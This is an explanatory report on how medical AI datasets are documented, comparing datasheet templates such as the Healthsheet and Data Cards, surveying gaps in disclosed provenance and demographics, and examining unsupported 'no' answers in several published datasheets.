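# Documentation gaps in medical AI datasets: unimodal bias, undisclosed provenance and self-certified datasheets

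## What is a datasheet, and what does it ask about a medical dataset?

A medical machine-learning dataset is a collection of patient images, records or signals that developers use to build and test models. It may contain chest X-rays, recordings of heart sounds, or the notes and laboratory values from an intensive care unit. Training a model on X-rays, for example, means adjusting it so that its outputs match the recorded diagnoses as often as possible. If those diagnoses are wrong, the model learns the errors, and testing it against the same diagnoses will not reveal them.

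A dataset's labels are the diagnoses or findings that a model has to predict. A doctor or a program may have assigned them, and a label error is a label that is wrong for its image or record. Metadata is information about the data, such as the patient's age, the scanner, the date, the hospital or the method of labelling. Makers usually divide a dataset into a training part, from which the model learns, and a test part, which developers hold back to test the model on new cases. Data leakage is overlap between the two parts. It makes a model look better than it is, because the model was trained on some of the test cases. Near-duplicates are copies of an image that differ only by changes such as resizing, cropping or file format. They can cause unnoticed leakage because a plain comparison of files will not match them.

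Datasets also differ in modality, the kind of data they hold, such as text, X-ray, MRI, ECG (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) or laboratory values. A dataset has unimodal bias if it holds only one modality, or if a model can answer its questions from one modality alone. To check for this bias in questions about images, researchers withhold the image and measure the model's score, which is called a text-only baseline.

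Much of this is invisible in the files themselves. A user who downloads a hundred thousand X-rays cannot see who labelled them or which patients the hospital left out. A dataset's provenance is the record of where its data came from and what people did to it. This record is more complicated for a dataset collection, a large dataset assembled from existing ones, because it includes the provenance of every part. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that users can detect some limitations themselves, but only the makers can know others. They describe an algorithm for allocating health care whose developers used past spending as the label for medical need. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A user looking at the cost column could not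 spot this mistake without knowing that costs stood in for need.

Smaller ambiguities also cause problems. In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts who make, use or study health data. One described long exchanges with data providers to learn whether "sex" in a table meant sex at birth or how the patient identified. Another asked whether a dataset defined a heart attack by blood test or by symptoms, because the definition affects which women and members of ethnic minorities are counted.

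### The datasheet and its seven sections

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, uses and upkeep. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They observed that every component in the electronics industry comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, while machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in December 2021.

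Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years. They first tested them by writing sample datasheets for two well-known non-medical datasets. They then revised the questions and, around the time they circulated the first draft, gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were more willing to answer legal and ethical questions when these were mixed in with the others, so Gebru and colleagues removed the separate section for them. After lawyers read the draft, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, which dataset makers can answer without judging whether they complied with the law.

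The seven sections of the final version follow the life of a dataset. *Motivation* covers why the makers built it and who funded it. *Composition* covers what it contains. *Collection process* covers how the data was acquired, over what period, and with what consent and ethical review. *Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling* covers what the makers did to the raw data. *Uses* covers which tasks the dataset is or is not suitable for. *Distribution* covers licences and access, and *maintenance* covers corrections, updates and how to contact the owner.

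Four questions in the composition section matter most for medical data:

- "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?"
- "Does the dataset contain data that might be considered confidential?"
- "Is it possible to identify individuals", either directly or in combination with other data?
- "Does the dataset contain data that might be considered sensitive in any way?"

The question on errors also covers noise and redundancies, so a dataset maker who answers "no" denies all three. A wrong diagnosis is an error, a blurred scan is noise, and a second copy of the same scan is a redundancy. The question on confidential data gives doctor–patient confidentiality as an example, so it covers clinical notes.

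De-identification means removing or masking details, such as names and dates, that point to a patient. Re-identification means linking a de-identified record back to a person, or to other records of the same person. The datasheet's question on identification covers indirect identification, so a maker who has deleted every name still has to consider whether someone could re-identify records by combining the remaining data with a second source.

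The question about sensitive data from Gebru and colleagues lists examples, including racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, sexual orientation, criminal history, genetic data and health data. A dataset of patients' scans or records therefore contains sensitive data as the question describes it, and the question makes no exception for data with the names removed.

Gebru and colleagues reworded their questions to discourage yes/no answers, but makers can still answer these four with "no" and no explanation. Each is a yes/no question followed by a request for a description that applies only if the answer is yes. Other questions on the same form are stricter. For instance, makers who say that their sample represents a larger population must describe how they validated the claim. None of the four questions above requires makers to describe how they validated their answer.

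### Other forms for the same purpose

The datasheet has several rivals, some partly descended from it. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), modelled on food packaging, gives a short overview of a dataset's "ingredients" before anyone builds on it. Its prototype applied seven sample modules to Dollars for Docs, the news organisation ProPublica's data on drug-company payments to doctors. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) redesigned the label so that readers can choose an intended use and see the information relevant to it.

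*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) draws on software engineering to propose a separate document for each stage of a dataset's life: a requirements specification, a design document, a diary of the work, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The testing report records evaluations and their results, including adversarial tests, in which the tester looks for harms such as privacy leaks. The paper also borrows engineering's advice to treat datasets as "guilty until proven innocent" and to hold independent reviews during and after development. Of all the schemes, this one comes closest to demanding evidence. It has no official name, but later writers call it Accountability Documentation.

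*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents the Data Card, a modular summary of a dataset that the three developed at Google while helping 12 teams write 22 cards. Its template covers 31 themes, with questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive human attributes, the broadest question is whether the dataset contains any. The next is whether the makers collected them deliberately or a user could infer them. The most detailed is why they were included and how that affects later use. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the broad questions were the easiest to answer but of relatively low use to readers, while the detailed ones were the hardest to answer and were the ones that helped people assess risk. A one-word answer to any of the datasheet's four questions gives only the broadest level of detail.

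Only the Healthsheet was made for health data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues revised the datasheet based on their interviews and tried the result on three public datasets. One was MIMIC-III, which holds the intensive care records of some 46,500 patients at a Boston hospital, and the other two were on multiple sclerosis. They added questions about dataset versions, the criteria for including patients, the languages a study used with patients, and the recording devices. The questions about labels are far more thorough than the datasheet's. Dataset makers have to state who labelled the data, how many people labelled each case, how often they agreed, and what share of the labels rests on a gold standard such as a biopsy. Another question covers whether anyone has audited the dataset and what the result was.

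On identification, however, the Healthsheet is arguably weaker than the original datasheet. It replaces the question of whether anyone could identify individuals with one about how the makers of a de-identified dataset tried to prevent re-identification, such as by removing patients with rare diseases or shifting dates. A maker can answer that question fully by describing a procedure, without saying whether it worked.

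### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together (standards for data diversity, inclusivity and generalisability) is an international programme that recommends what dataset documentation should disclose. It doesn't prescribe a form, but refers makers to the datasheet and the Healthsheet for a structure. Alderman and colleagues set out its 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting health datasets and 11 on using them to develop AI. The 18 cover the origin of the data, sampling, changes over time, which patient groups are present and absent, missing data, bias in collection and in labels, the protection of identities, and any formal assessment of bias or social impact. Under the recommendations, makers should disclose a limitation even if they are unsure whether it matters.

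The programme compiled its list through a Delphi process, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. The first draft came from a systematic review of earlier standards and a survey of experts. The first online round had 194 participants and the second had 106. The organisers held a third round, with 71 participants, for a single late proposal. Excluding an item required votes from at least 75% of respondents, and no item reached that threshold. Then 26 people met in Birmingham for two days in June 2023, amended the items one by one and kept those with at least 70% of votes in favour. They removed three items and added one.

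These figures show that the cuts came from the 26 people in the room, while the online rounds improved the wording. Excluding an item online took a three-quarters majority, which is a very high bar, and Alderman and colleagues concede that tired respondents may simply accept most items. Still, the whole process involved more than 350 people from 58 countries, including patients and regulators, and no other documentation scheme for health data has comparable backing. But the list is a consensus on what dataset makers should disclose, and it binds nobody unless a funder, journal or regulator requires it. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian medical device regulators and Britain's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations, but that tools for putting them into practice are still lacking.

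### How far the forms agree

In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that it matters a good deal which of the five forms or the list of recommendations a dataset's maker chooses. Six annotators, one for each form and one for STANDING Together, broke every question in the templates into the separate pieces of information it requests and gave matching pieces the same name across forms. They settled disagreements by discussion. A language model then flagged similar descriptions so that the team could merge the remaining duplicates.

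The result was 138 distinct pieces of information, of which 76, or 55%, occur in one form only.

| Form | Pieces of information requested | Of these, in no other form |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 47 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 43 | 14 |
| Accountability Documentation | 49 | 21 |
| Healthsheet | 67 | 12 |
| Data Card | 53 | 28 |

The Healthsheet contains almost everything in the datasheet. The only item unique to the datasheet is the question about the risk of identifying individuals, which the Healthsheet replaced. Only the Nutrition Label has questions about who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the data, which is useful to know about any set of answers.

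Heinke and colleagues split the STANDING Together recommendations on documentation into 51 items in the same way. The Healthsheet covers the most items, 29 of the 51 (57%), and the Data Card covers the fewest, 16. Thirteen items appear in none of the five forms, including the makers' competing interests, their attempts to reduce bias, and the bias that labelling may have introduced. So a maker could complete all five forms conscientiously and still leave out information that the consensus process judged necessary.

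The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because they depend on judgments about where one piece of information ends and the next begins, as Heinke and colleagues acknowledge. A Data Card in particular can also hold more than its template requests. A different team would probably have arrived at a total other than 138, but it is unlikely to have found the forms interchangeable. The comparison also covers only what makers have to address, so a form can score well even if the answers on it are false.

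### Self-certified answers

A self-certified answer is a statement that the makers of a dataset give about their own work, with no evidence attached and no outside check. For example, they might write that the dataset contains no errors. If they attached a second reading of a sample of the scans by other radiologists, the reader would have evidence to examine. In an audit, people examine the data or its sources directly to check the dataset or its documentation.

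A self-certified datasheet can be honest and careful. A dataset's makers usually know the most about it, and some of what they know is available from nobody else. Rostamzadeh and colleagues learned this when they completed a Healthsheet for MIMIC-III as outsiders. They could describe one redundancy precisely, explaining that the hospital's system copies laboratory values into a second table so that staff can see them on the patient's chart. But they answered the question about confidential data with "We believe it does not, but could not guarantee," and they could not easily find any information on earlier audits. They proposed that a dataset's owners and creators verify the contents of its Healthsheet, which would bring in better knowledge but make the answers self-certified.

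Pushkarna and colleagues saw dataset teams copy a finished Data Card from a similar dataset and adapt it, which led to "identical but inaccurate responses" and carried old errors into new cards. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. The first remedy was to give each new card two reviewers who knew the field but not the dataset, and their comments were largely speculative. Although this evidence comes from one company, any reviewer who reads only the document can judge whether it is clear and complete, but not whether it is true.

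Gebru and colleagues, who invented the datasheet, said they wanted makers to reflect on what they were doing and users to have the information to choose well. They opposed automating the process because they wanted to preserve that reflection, although a program could count some things more reliably than a person. In a January 2020 draft, they wrote that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The 2021 version omits this sentence, but nothing in it presents datasheets as verification or proof. The same draft describes the international standards behind datasheets for electronic components, which specify manufacturing conditions, operating characteristics and tests. The makers of a medical dataset have no equivalent set of tests to report against when they answer the question on errors, noise and redundancies.

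## How many medical datasets are documented, and what is missing?

A dataset's documentation can be missing, incomplete, or complete but wrong. These problems need different remedies, and a survey that just reads documents can reliably detect only the first two. Several teams have now counted both in medical datasets.

### How many datasets have a form?

Besides comparing the templates, Heinke and colleagues searched for copies completed for real datasets. They first checked the papers and websites that introduced each template for examples. They then listed everything that had cited those papers by 18 March 2024, kept the English-language journal articles available through their university library, and used a program to search the text for terms such as "datasheet". A person read in full any article that used the terms at least twice. In September 2024 they searched the code-sharing site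 GitHub for the wording of specific questions from each template, because broad terms such as "datasheet" returned mostly irrelevant files. They also included any completed templates they found by chance.

The search returned 3,077 items, and the team screened 919 of them by hand. They found 260 completed forms for 254 datasets, since some datasets have more than one form.

| Form | Completed forms found | Of these, for health datasets |
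|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 176 | 11 |
| Data Card | 55 | 1 |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 24 | 4 |
| Healthsheet | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability Documentation | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to 257, so three forms are missing from the published figures. Only 18 describe health datasets, which Heinke and colleagues define as data from human subjects in a health-related study. Nobody knows how many such datasets exist, but 18 is very few. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) identified 249 biomedical image analysis competitions from 2018 to 2023 alone, and 71% of them were new rather than repeats.

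*Datasheets for Datasets* is cited far more often than it is used. Heinke and colleagues found 1,888 works that cite it and were able to analyse 1,332 of them. Only 64 of those, under 5%, contained or mentioned a datasheet.

The search missed some forms. It kept only journal articles, although machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and it excluded articles that used the word "datasheet" only once before anyone read them. The GitHub search depended on makers keeping the template's wording. Datasheets stored with the data on a medical repository, or behind an access agreement, would have turned up only by another route. Heinke and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted forms used inside companies and universities. They also left out the dataset cards on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, because they regard these as quick summaries.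 Even if the search missed nine out of every ten health forms, the true total would still be below 200.

There are some signs of newer uptake. *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata* (2025) describes how Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme that builds datasets for AI, turned the datasheet's questions into a machine-readable specification. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, a datasheet for a dataset on diseases of the central retina, has appeared since the search closed. Neither provides a new count of documented datasets. For AI datasets in general, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports on README files, which are far more basic than datasheets and in which makers usually describe what they are sharing. Of 3,338 datasets behind openly shared models and applications, 1,158 (35%) had no README.

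### What makers and users think of the forms

Heinke and colleagues also surveyed 29 people between July and September 2024. Five made health datasets, 14 used them to develop AI, and ten did both. About nine in ten had heard of the datasheet and 17 had prepared or used one, but six had heard of Accountability Documentation. Each participant reviewed the template of a randomly assigned form and could then review others. Users found the templates useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. Makers were less positive about how easy the forms would be to prepare, with ten of their 24 evaluations neutral and six "difficult".

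These answers suggest that ignorance isn't the main obstacle, at least among people like the participants. But the team recruited them at a Bridge2AI meeting and an eye-research conference, through social media, and from their own contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who already care about documentation. Each form received four to six evaluations from makers and seven to eleven from users, so the Healthsheet's perfect score for usefulness is based on eleven opinions at most. Participants also rated blank templates, so the scores don't measure how useful they would find the completed forms.

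Heinke and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the work of completing a form, the lack of career or funding rewards for doing so, non-binding guidance, and a research culture that favours fast publication. The survey did not test this explanation, although it fits the finding that respondents liked the forms more than they used them.

### Gaps in the documentation that exists

A dataset without one of these forms may still be documented in a journal article or on a website. *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* (Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues, 2024) examines what is missing from the documentation of datasets that developers used for medical AI during the pandemic. The researchers looked for datasets by screening articles in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, and by searching Google Dataset Search. They assessed 192 datasets on metadata completeness,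 composition, data access and ethics.

48% of the datasets documented the patients' country of origin and 43% reported age. Fewer than 25% included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. The datasets also often lacked information on labelling, ethical review or consent, and many reused older data, including children's chest X-rays, without making it properly traceable.

Documentation is also incomplete for medical imaging competitions, which are not organised under emergency conditions. In these competitions, teams build models for the same task on the same data, and other researchers often reuse the data as a benchmark for years. For a study by Reinke and colleagues, thirty observers working double-blind recorded what the organisers had disclosed about 458 tasks, mostly on competition websites, in papers and in the design documents that organisers register in advance. The organisers reported the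 sex distribution for 30% of tasks. They gave a sufficiently detailed age distribution for 5% and partial information, such as a mean age, for another 26%. They did not describe the study population in 41% of tasks, the scanner or other device in 43%, or any de-identification procedure in 40%. For 74%, they gave no figure for how much annotators disagreed with each other or with themselves.

Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, looked at fewer datasets in more detail. They built a checklist called BEAMRAD, with 45 items in 11 sections that range from the motive for creating a dataset to its sources of error. They drew on the datasheet, the BIAS guideline for reporting imaging competitions, and CHARMS, a checklist for reviewing studies of prediction models. They applied BEAMRAD to 37 public datasets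 released between January 2019 and June 2023: 15 of MRI scans, 5 of colour photographs of the back of the eye, and 17 of ECGs. For each item, they divided the number of datasets that provided the information by the number for which it was relevant, so datasets without annotations were left out of the calculation for items about annotators.

| Information | Datasets whose makers provided it |
|---|---|
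| Where the data came from geographically | 34 of 37 |
| When the makers acquired it | 17 of 37 |
| How they anonymised it | 7 of 37 |
| What its limitations are | 7 of 37 |
| Which data is missing | 5 of 37 |
| How large the main sources of error are | 4 of 37 |

The makers described what they had done much better than what might be wrong with the result. Nearly all gave their motive, and all 18 who had preprocessed their data described the steps in full. But they mentioned possible annotation errors for only 7 of the 20 image datasets and 1 of the 17 ECG datasets. This information can be collected. For one eye dataset, the makers kept monitoring their annotators, excluded anyone whose performance fell below a threshold, and had others re-grade all of that person's images.

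The BIAS guideline had been available to the makers of the image datasets since 2018, while Galanty and colleagues found no specific guidelines for describing datasets on PhysioNet, which hosts the ECG data. Yet they found no significant difference in how much the two groups documented. This suggests that publishing a guideline does little by itself to improve documentation. The evidence is thin, though, because they examined only 37 datasets from two platforms, chose them to demonstrate their tool, and included no X-rays or CT scans.

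The percentages from different surveys are hard to compare because their samples and checklists differ. Reinke and colleagues found that organisers reported at least something about de-identification for 60% of tasks, while Galanty and colleagues found information on anonymisation for only 19% of datasets. The review *State of abdominal CT datasets* notes that no established quality checklist exists for public medical imaging datasets, so it uses one adapted from tools made for other purposes.

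Survey results also depend on where the surveyor looks for documentation. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for medical imaging datasets and scores four well-known ones against it. They met 29% of the requirements on average and 8% of those on provenance. Two of the four lost marks on quality because they did not include figures on agreement between annotators in a structured file within the dataset, as the standard requires, even though those figures were published in competition papers or could be computed from the raw annotations. The standard did not exist when the makers released their datasets, so the low scores are unsurprising, and *VIDS* presents them as a sign that a standard was missing, not as a criticism of the makers.

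Some gaps appear only after the data has been collected. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public imaging datasets and found enough information on age in 117 to estimate how many patients were children. Sixteen of the 180 contained data from earlier public datasets, and eight of those sixteen left out pat ages that the earlier datasets had included.

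Even a nearly complete description can be useless to readers who don't know its language. Finland's national catalogue of health data for reuse covers 2,835 datasets and describes about 98% of their variables. According to *Measuring the Installed Base* (2026), only 213 of the datasets have an English label, although the European regulation behind such catalogues is meant to help people find data across borders.

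### Why a missing field matters

Suppose that developers test a model on X-rays from 100,000 patients, one each, and the model is wrong for 10% of them. They want to know how often it is wrong for women. If *p* is the share of women among the patients, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for women and men:

0.10 = *p* × (error rate for women) + (1 − *p*) × (error rate for men)

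If the dataset does not record sex, the developers know only the 0.10, and they cannot work out the other three quantities from one equation.

Now suppose that the makers report that 30% of the patients were women, but do not say which ones. The developers then know *p*, but not the error rate for women or for men. An overall error rate of 10% could mean that the model is wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men, or for 24% of women and 4% of men (0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%). At the extreme, all 10,000 errors could be among the 30,000 women, for an error rate of 33%. Testing on ten million patients would measure the overall rate more precisely, but would not narrow the range of possible rates for women.

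Organisers reported the sex distribution for 30% of competition tasks. These figures can reveal imbalance, but calculating a model's error rate by sex requires the sex of each patient in the test data. The same applies to age, ethnicity, hospital and scanner. A survey that gives datasets credit for summary figures will therefore overstate how many allow this kind of check.

Erdman and colleagues were able to measure how false alarms varied with age in children because a Vietnamese chest X-ray dataset records each child's age. They trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on four chest X-ray datasets made up mainly of adults, then tested them on healthy children aged up to ten from the Vietnamese dataset. Since the children were healthy, every finding of an enlarged heart was a false alarm. Younger children had more false alarms whichever dataset the model was trained on, and the correlation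 between age and the false-alarm rate was −0.93. The team saw no consistent pattern with age in healthy adults.

The likely reason is that a young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's. Adjusting the images for differences in contrast did not remove the problem. If the Vietnamese dataset had not included ages, the team could have calculated an overall false-alarm rate for children but could not have seen that the rate was highest for the youngest.

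### Is medicine worse than other fields?

Such gaps are common throughout machine learning. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. They read only the web page where users download the data. They checked each page against a list of fields based largely on the datasheet, marking each field as present, absent or not applicable.

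Very few of the datasets had more than half of the applicable information. While 95% had descriptions of tasks for which people had already used the data, only 4% had information on confidentiality. Of the 38 datasets about people, 15% had a description of whether individuals or groups could be identified, and 3% had one of how sensitive the data was. Errors, noise or redundancies were described for 28% of the datasets on one repository, 16% on another and 8% on a third. Confidentiality, identifiability, sensitivity and errors are the subjects of the four datasheet questions that matter most for medical data, and dataset makers rarely address any of them. Popular datasets tend to be old, as Rondina and colleagues note, and many date from a time when people cared less about documentation.

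Repositories strongly influenced what was documented. All 50 datasets on the two repositories that build licence information into their standard description had it, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, found the same pattern in journals. They used a language model to extract information from 4,041 data papers (articles that describe a dataset) in two multidisciplinary journals. Of these papers, 97% gave recommended uses, which the journals' submission guidelines request, while 8% gave limits on how far the data generalises. The share giving limits rose from about 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2022. Of the papers on data about people, 12% mentioned social concerns such as bias or privacy. Dataset makers seem to supply mostly what the journal or repository requests, so adding a question to its submission form seems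 more promising than adding it to a voluntary template.

*CroissantMiner* (2026), a newer study, checks 602 papers that introduce machine-learning datasets to see how many of 30 fields they cover. Most of the fields come from Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing such datasets. The papers covered 19.2 fields on average. More than 90% discussed limitations, compared with the 8% that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found. But Giner-Miguelez and colleagues looked specifically for uses to avoid and limits on generalisation, in journals that mostly publish data from other sciences, so a general paragraph on limitations would probably count in *CroissantMiner* but not in their study. Fewer than 25% of the 602 papers had information on missing data or on the period of collection. Information on missing data was also among the rarest items in Galanty and colleagues' medical datasets,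 so medicine seems to share this weakness with the rest of machine learning.

### Complete documents that are wrong

All of these surveys give credit for information that is present. Rondina and colleagues score a field as 1 if a reader can retrieve the information, and they treat completeness as something to establish before correctness. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues do not penalise a paper for thin or incomplete detail. These rules are reasonable for measuring completeness, but they give a false statement about a dataset's errors as much credit as a true one, and more than a field left blank. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy Data Cards from similar datasets, including the old mistakes, and those cards would have scored well.

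Comparing what a dataset's makers have written in different places can sometimes reveal a false statement without examining the data. Reinke and colleagues did this for licences, the terms on which others may use a dataset. Of the 398 tasks whose licence information they could interpret, about 20% had conflicting licences for the same dataset on the competition's website, in its design document or in its publication, so at least one of the statements must be wrong or out of date. Only 40% of the peer-reviewed competitions applied the licence that the conference chairs had approved. A survey that only checked whether a licence was present would have passed many of these datasets.

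This method works only if the makers contradict themselves. If they repeat the same mistake everywhere, or make a claim only once, someone has to audit the data to check it. Most of what users of a medical dataset need to know requires such an audit, including whether the diagnoses are right and whether the same scan appears twice.

Scoring documents for completeness can also reward unsupported answers. Makers who have never searched for duplicates score higher if they answer "no" to the question about redundancies than if they leave it blank.

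## What does a "no" in a datasheet prove?

Completed datasheets for medical datasets are rare, but enough exist to compare their "no" answers. Some of these answers are correct, some conflict with other pages of the same paper, and many are too brief to show what the dataset's makers checked.

### The FEDMEKI datasheet

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FEDMEKI*, present a benchmark for federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient data. They assembled it from seven public sources, so it is a dataset collection, and it has about 95,000 samples for eight tasks. The tasks include finding cloudy areas of lung on chest X-rays, recognising abnormal ECGs and predicting which intensive care patients will die. The data for predicting deaths, 38,129 samples, comes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database. The paper's appendix contains a datasheet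 with these answers:

| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Information missing from individual samples | "No." |
| Errors, noise or redundancies | Some questions may be ungrammatical, "but not critical" |
| Confidential data | "No." |
| Whether the dataset relates to people | "Yes." |
| Sensitive data | "No. The source datasets are already de-identified." |
| Ethical review | "N/A" |
| Restrictions imposed by third parties | "No." |

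Wang and colleagues left out the question of whether anyone could identify individuals from the data.

Wang and colleagues' "no" on sensitive data is wrong for the question as worded. The question covers health data even with the names removed, and FEDMEKI consists of X-rays, ECGs, vital signs and laboratory results. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe medical data as containing "highly sensitive patient information". When Rostamzadeh and colleagues answered the same question about MIMIC-III, they wrote that it contains health data "in a non-identifiable way" and listed the fields it holds on each patient: insurance, language, religion, marital status, ethnicity and gender. FEDMEKI takes 48 clinical measurements from MIMIC-III, such as heart rate and blood glucose, and apparently none of those fields, so for this part of the data a "no" might be right about religion or ethnicity, though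 not about health data.

The "N/A" on ethical review is harder to judge, since reusing public data may not have required a new review. But in another appendix, Wang and colleagues report that an ethics committee approved the publication of PTB-XL, the source of their ECG recordings, and they could have given this approval as their answer.

The "no" on third-party restrictions also conflicts with an appendix, where Wang and colleagues explain that MIMIC-III is available for non-profit use and that users need an approved application. They distribute scripts for processing the sources, which users download themselves. Wang and colleagues may therefore have been thinking only of the scripts, although the question is about restrictions on the data.

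The answer on errors, noise and redundancies covers very little of the dataset. It explains that a program created questions by filling in templates, which can produce mistakes such as a wrong verb tense. Only two of the eight tasks contain questions, and together they have 2,000 samples, about 2% of the total. The answer does not mention the X-rays, diagnoses or intensive care measurements.

It also doesn't mention noise in the ECGs, although one of the eight tasks is to describe that noise. The recordings for this task come from *ECG-QA* (2023), a set of questions about ECGs with labels for four kinds of noise: baseline drift, static noise, burst noise and electrode problems. Noise affects what anyone can measure from a recording. When calculating the heart's electrical axis, for instance, *ECG-QA* left out recordings with noise in either of the two leads needed.

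There is probably a redundancy too. *ECG-QA* takes its recordings from PTB-XL, and Wang and colleagues included all the available PTB-XL recordings in a different task, recognising abnormal ECGs, with about 80% of them used for training. Many recordings in the noise task are therefore likely to be in the training data as well, although the paper describes the two groups of tasks as independent. The model would have seen those ECGs in training, though not the answers to the noise questions. Anyone with both sets of files could check this by comparing recording numbers.

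The datasheet conflicts with the rest of the paper in other places too. It names VQA-RAD as the source of the questions about medical images, but the appendix on that task describes and links to a different dataset, SLAKE. It also lists five training tasks and three validation tasks, while the paper's table has four of each. These may be harmless slips, but they suggest that nobody compared the datasheet with the rest of the paper before publication.

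### The same wording in earlier datasheets

The answer about ungrammatical questions appears word for word in the datasheet for *EHRXQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about hospital records and chest X-rays. It makes more sense there because all of that dataset's questions were written from templates. The two datasheets also have identical answers on sensitive data, future updates, support for older versions and the dataset's impact on the people in it. Both include a promise of new "QA templates" (templates for questions and answers), and both omit the question on identifying individuals. The datasheets do not show why their answers match.

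An earlier datasheet, in *EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), has a similar answer on errors. The dataset pairs questions from hospital staff with the database queries that answer them. Lee and colleagues write that the final questions can "sound unnatural or be grammatically incorrect", depending on the values that fill the slots. Their answer does not cover possible mistakes in the queries, which four graduate students wrote by hand over five months.

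Lee and colleagues' datasheet, unlike those for *EHRXQA* and FEDMEKI, keeps the question on identifying individuals and describes a precaution they took. Their sources, MIMIC-III and a second intensive care database, were already de-identified, but they altered patient details further. In the paper, they explain that a question about which drug a numbered patient received after a diabetes diagnosis reveals that this patient has diabetes, and someone with outside knowledge might then work out who it is. They do not say in their datasheet answer whether the alterations worked, but they give readers a specific measure to examine.

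On other questions, their datasheet is no better than the later ones. They answer "N/A" to the question about confidential data and "The dataset is already de-identified" to the one about sensitive data. They report no third-party restrictions, although they tell readers in their paper to request credentialed access to both databases.

### Datasheets with fuller answers

Other makers report problems in detail. For *AMPLIFAI*, Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues (2026) assembled 590 liver CT examinations from four public datasets, and radiologists marked suspicious areas and rated how likely each was to be cancer. Their answer on errors and noise lists eight problems, including disagreement between radiologists, movement between scans, missing scans, differences between scanners and a shortage of benign cases. They add that earlier research found radiologists' outlines varied by 10–30%, and that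 they removed one case because it contained the same scan twice.

In the same datasheet, Kulkarni and colleagues answer just "No." to whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, whether anyone could identify individuals from it and whether it contains sensitive data. The data are CT scans of patients under investigation for liver cancer, so the answer on sensitive data is wrong for the same reason as in FEDMEKI. The answer on identifying individuals may be right, but they give no evidence for it, and elsewhere in the datasheet they tell users not to try to identify anyone. That instruction may be a routine precaution, but it would be unnecessary if identification were impossible.

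For *KorMedMCQA*, Kweon, Choi and colleagues (2024) collected 7,469 questions from Korean licensing examinations for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. They disclose that some official answers were wrong and that some questions refer to a missing picture, such as an ECG. Four professionals found these problems when reviewing 200 questions that at least two of three leading language models had answered incorrectly. About 2% had a wrong official answer and 4% had a fault in the question. Kweon and colleagues plan to correct both in the next version. They answer "no" on confidential data because the examining institute had already published all the questions, which readers can check.

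Even this datasheet contains a contradiction, since Kweon and colleagues also answer that no information is missing. They explain their "no" on sensitive data by writing that the source data "has been already de-identified", which is an odd description of published exam questions.

| Dataset | Errors, noise and redundancies | Identifying individuals | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSQL | Unnatural or ungrammatical questions | Makers altered patient details further | "The dataset is already de-identified." |
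| EHRXQA | Ungrammatical questions | Question left out | "No", sources de-identified |
| FEDMEKI | Ungrammatical questions | Question left out | "No", sources de-identified |
| KorMedMCQA | Wrong official answers, missing pictures | Question left out | "No", source de-identified |
| AMPLIFAI | Eight problems | "No." | "No." |

Five datasheets are too few to show how common any of this is, especially since three come from research groups at the same Korean institute, KAIST. But in these five, the makers are more open about errors than about privacy, and they treat de-identification as a reason to answer "no" on sensitive data.

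Two other medical datasheets show that makers can de-identify a dataset and still disclose the sensitive information left in it. *Intelligent Sight and Sound* (2022) describes a dataset on chronic cancer pain from which the makers removed names, birth dates, addresses and record numbers. Under the question about confidential data, they still report that the dataset contains personally identifying information in the form of "people's video, faces, and medical discussions". The datasheet for *CSAW-M* (2021), a dataset of breast X-rays from about 10,000 women in the Stockholm area, gives a short explanation for both privacy questions: users must agree not to try to identify anyone, and the sensitive attributes appear only in binary form.

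Gebru and colleagues set a similar example in a sample datasheet for a collection of film reviews. They disclosed that the raw data contained names and email addresses, even though these were already public.

### Three meanings of "no"

If a dataset's makers answer "no" to the datasheet's question about redundancies, they may mean that none exist, that they looked and found none, or that they did not look. The datasheet has no separate fields for these meanings.

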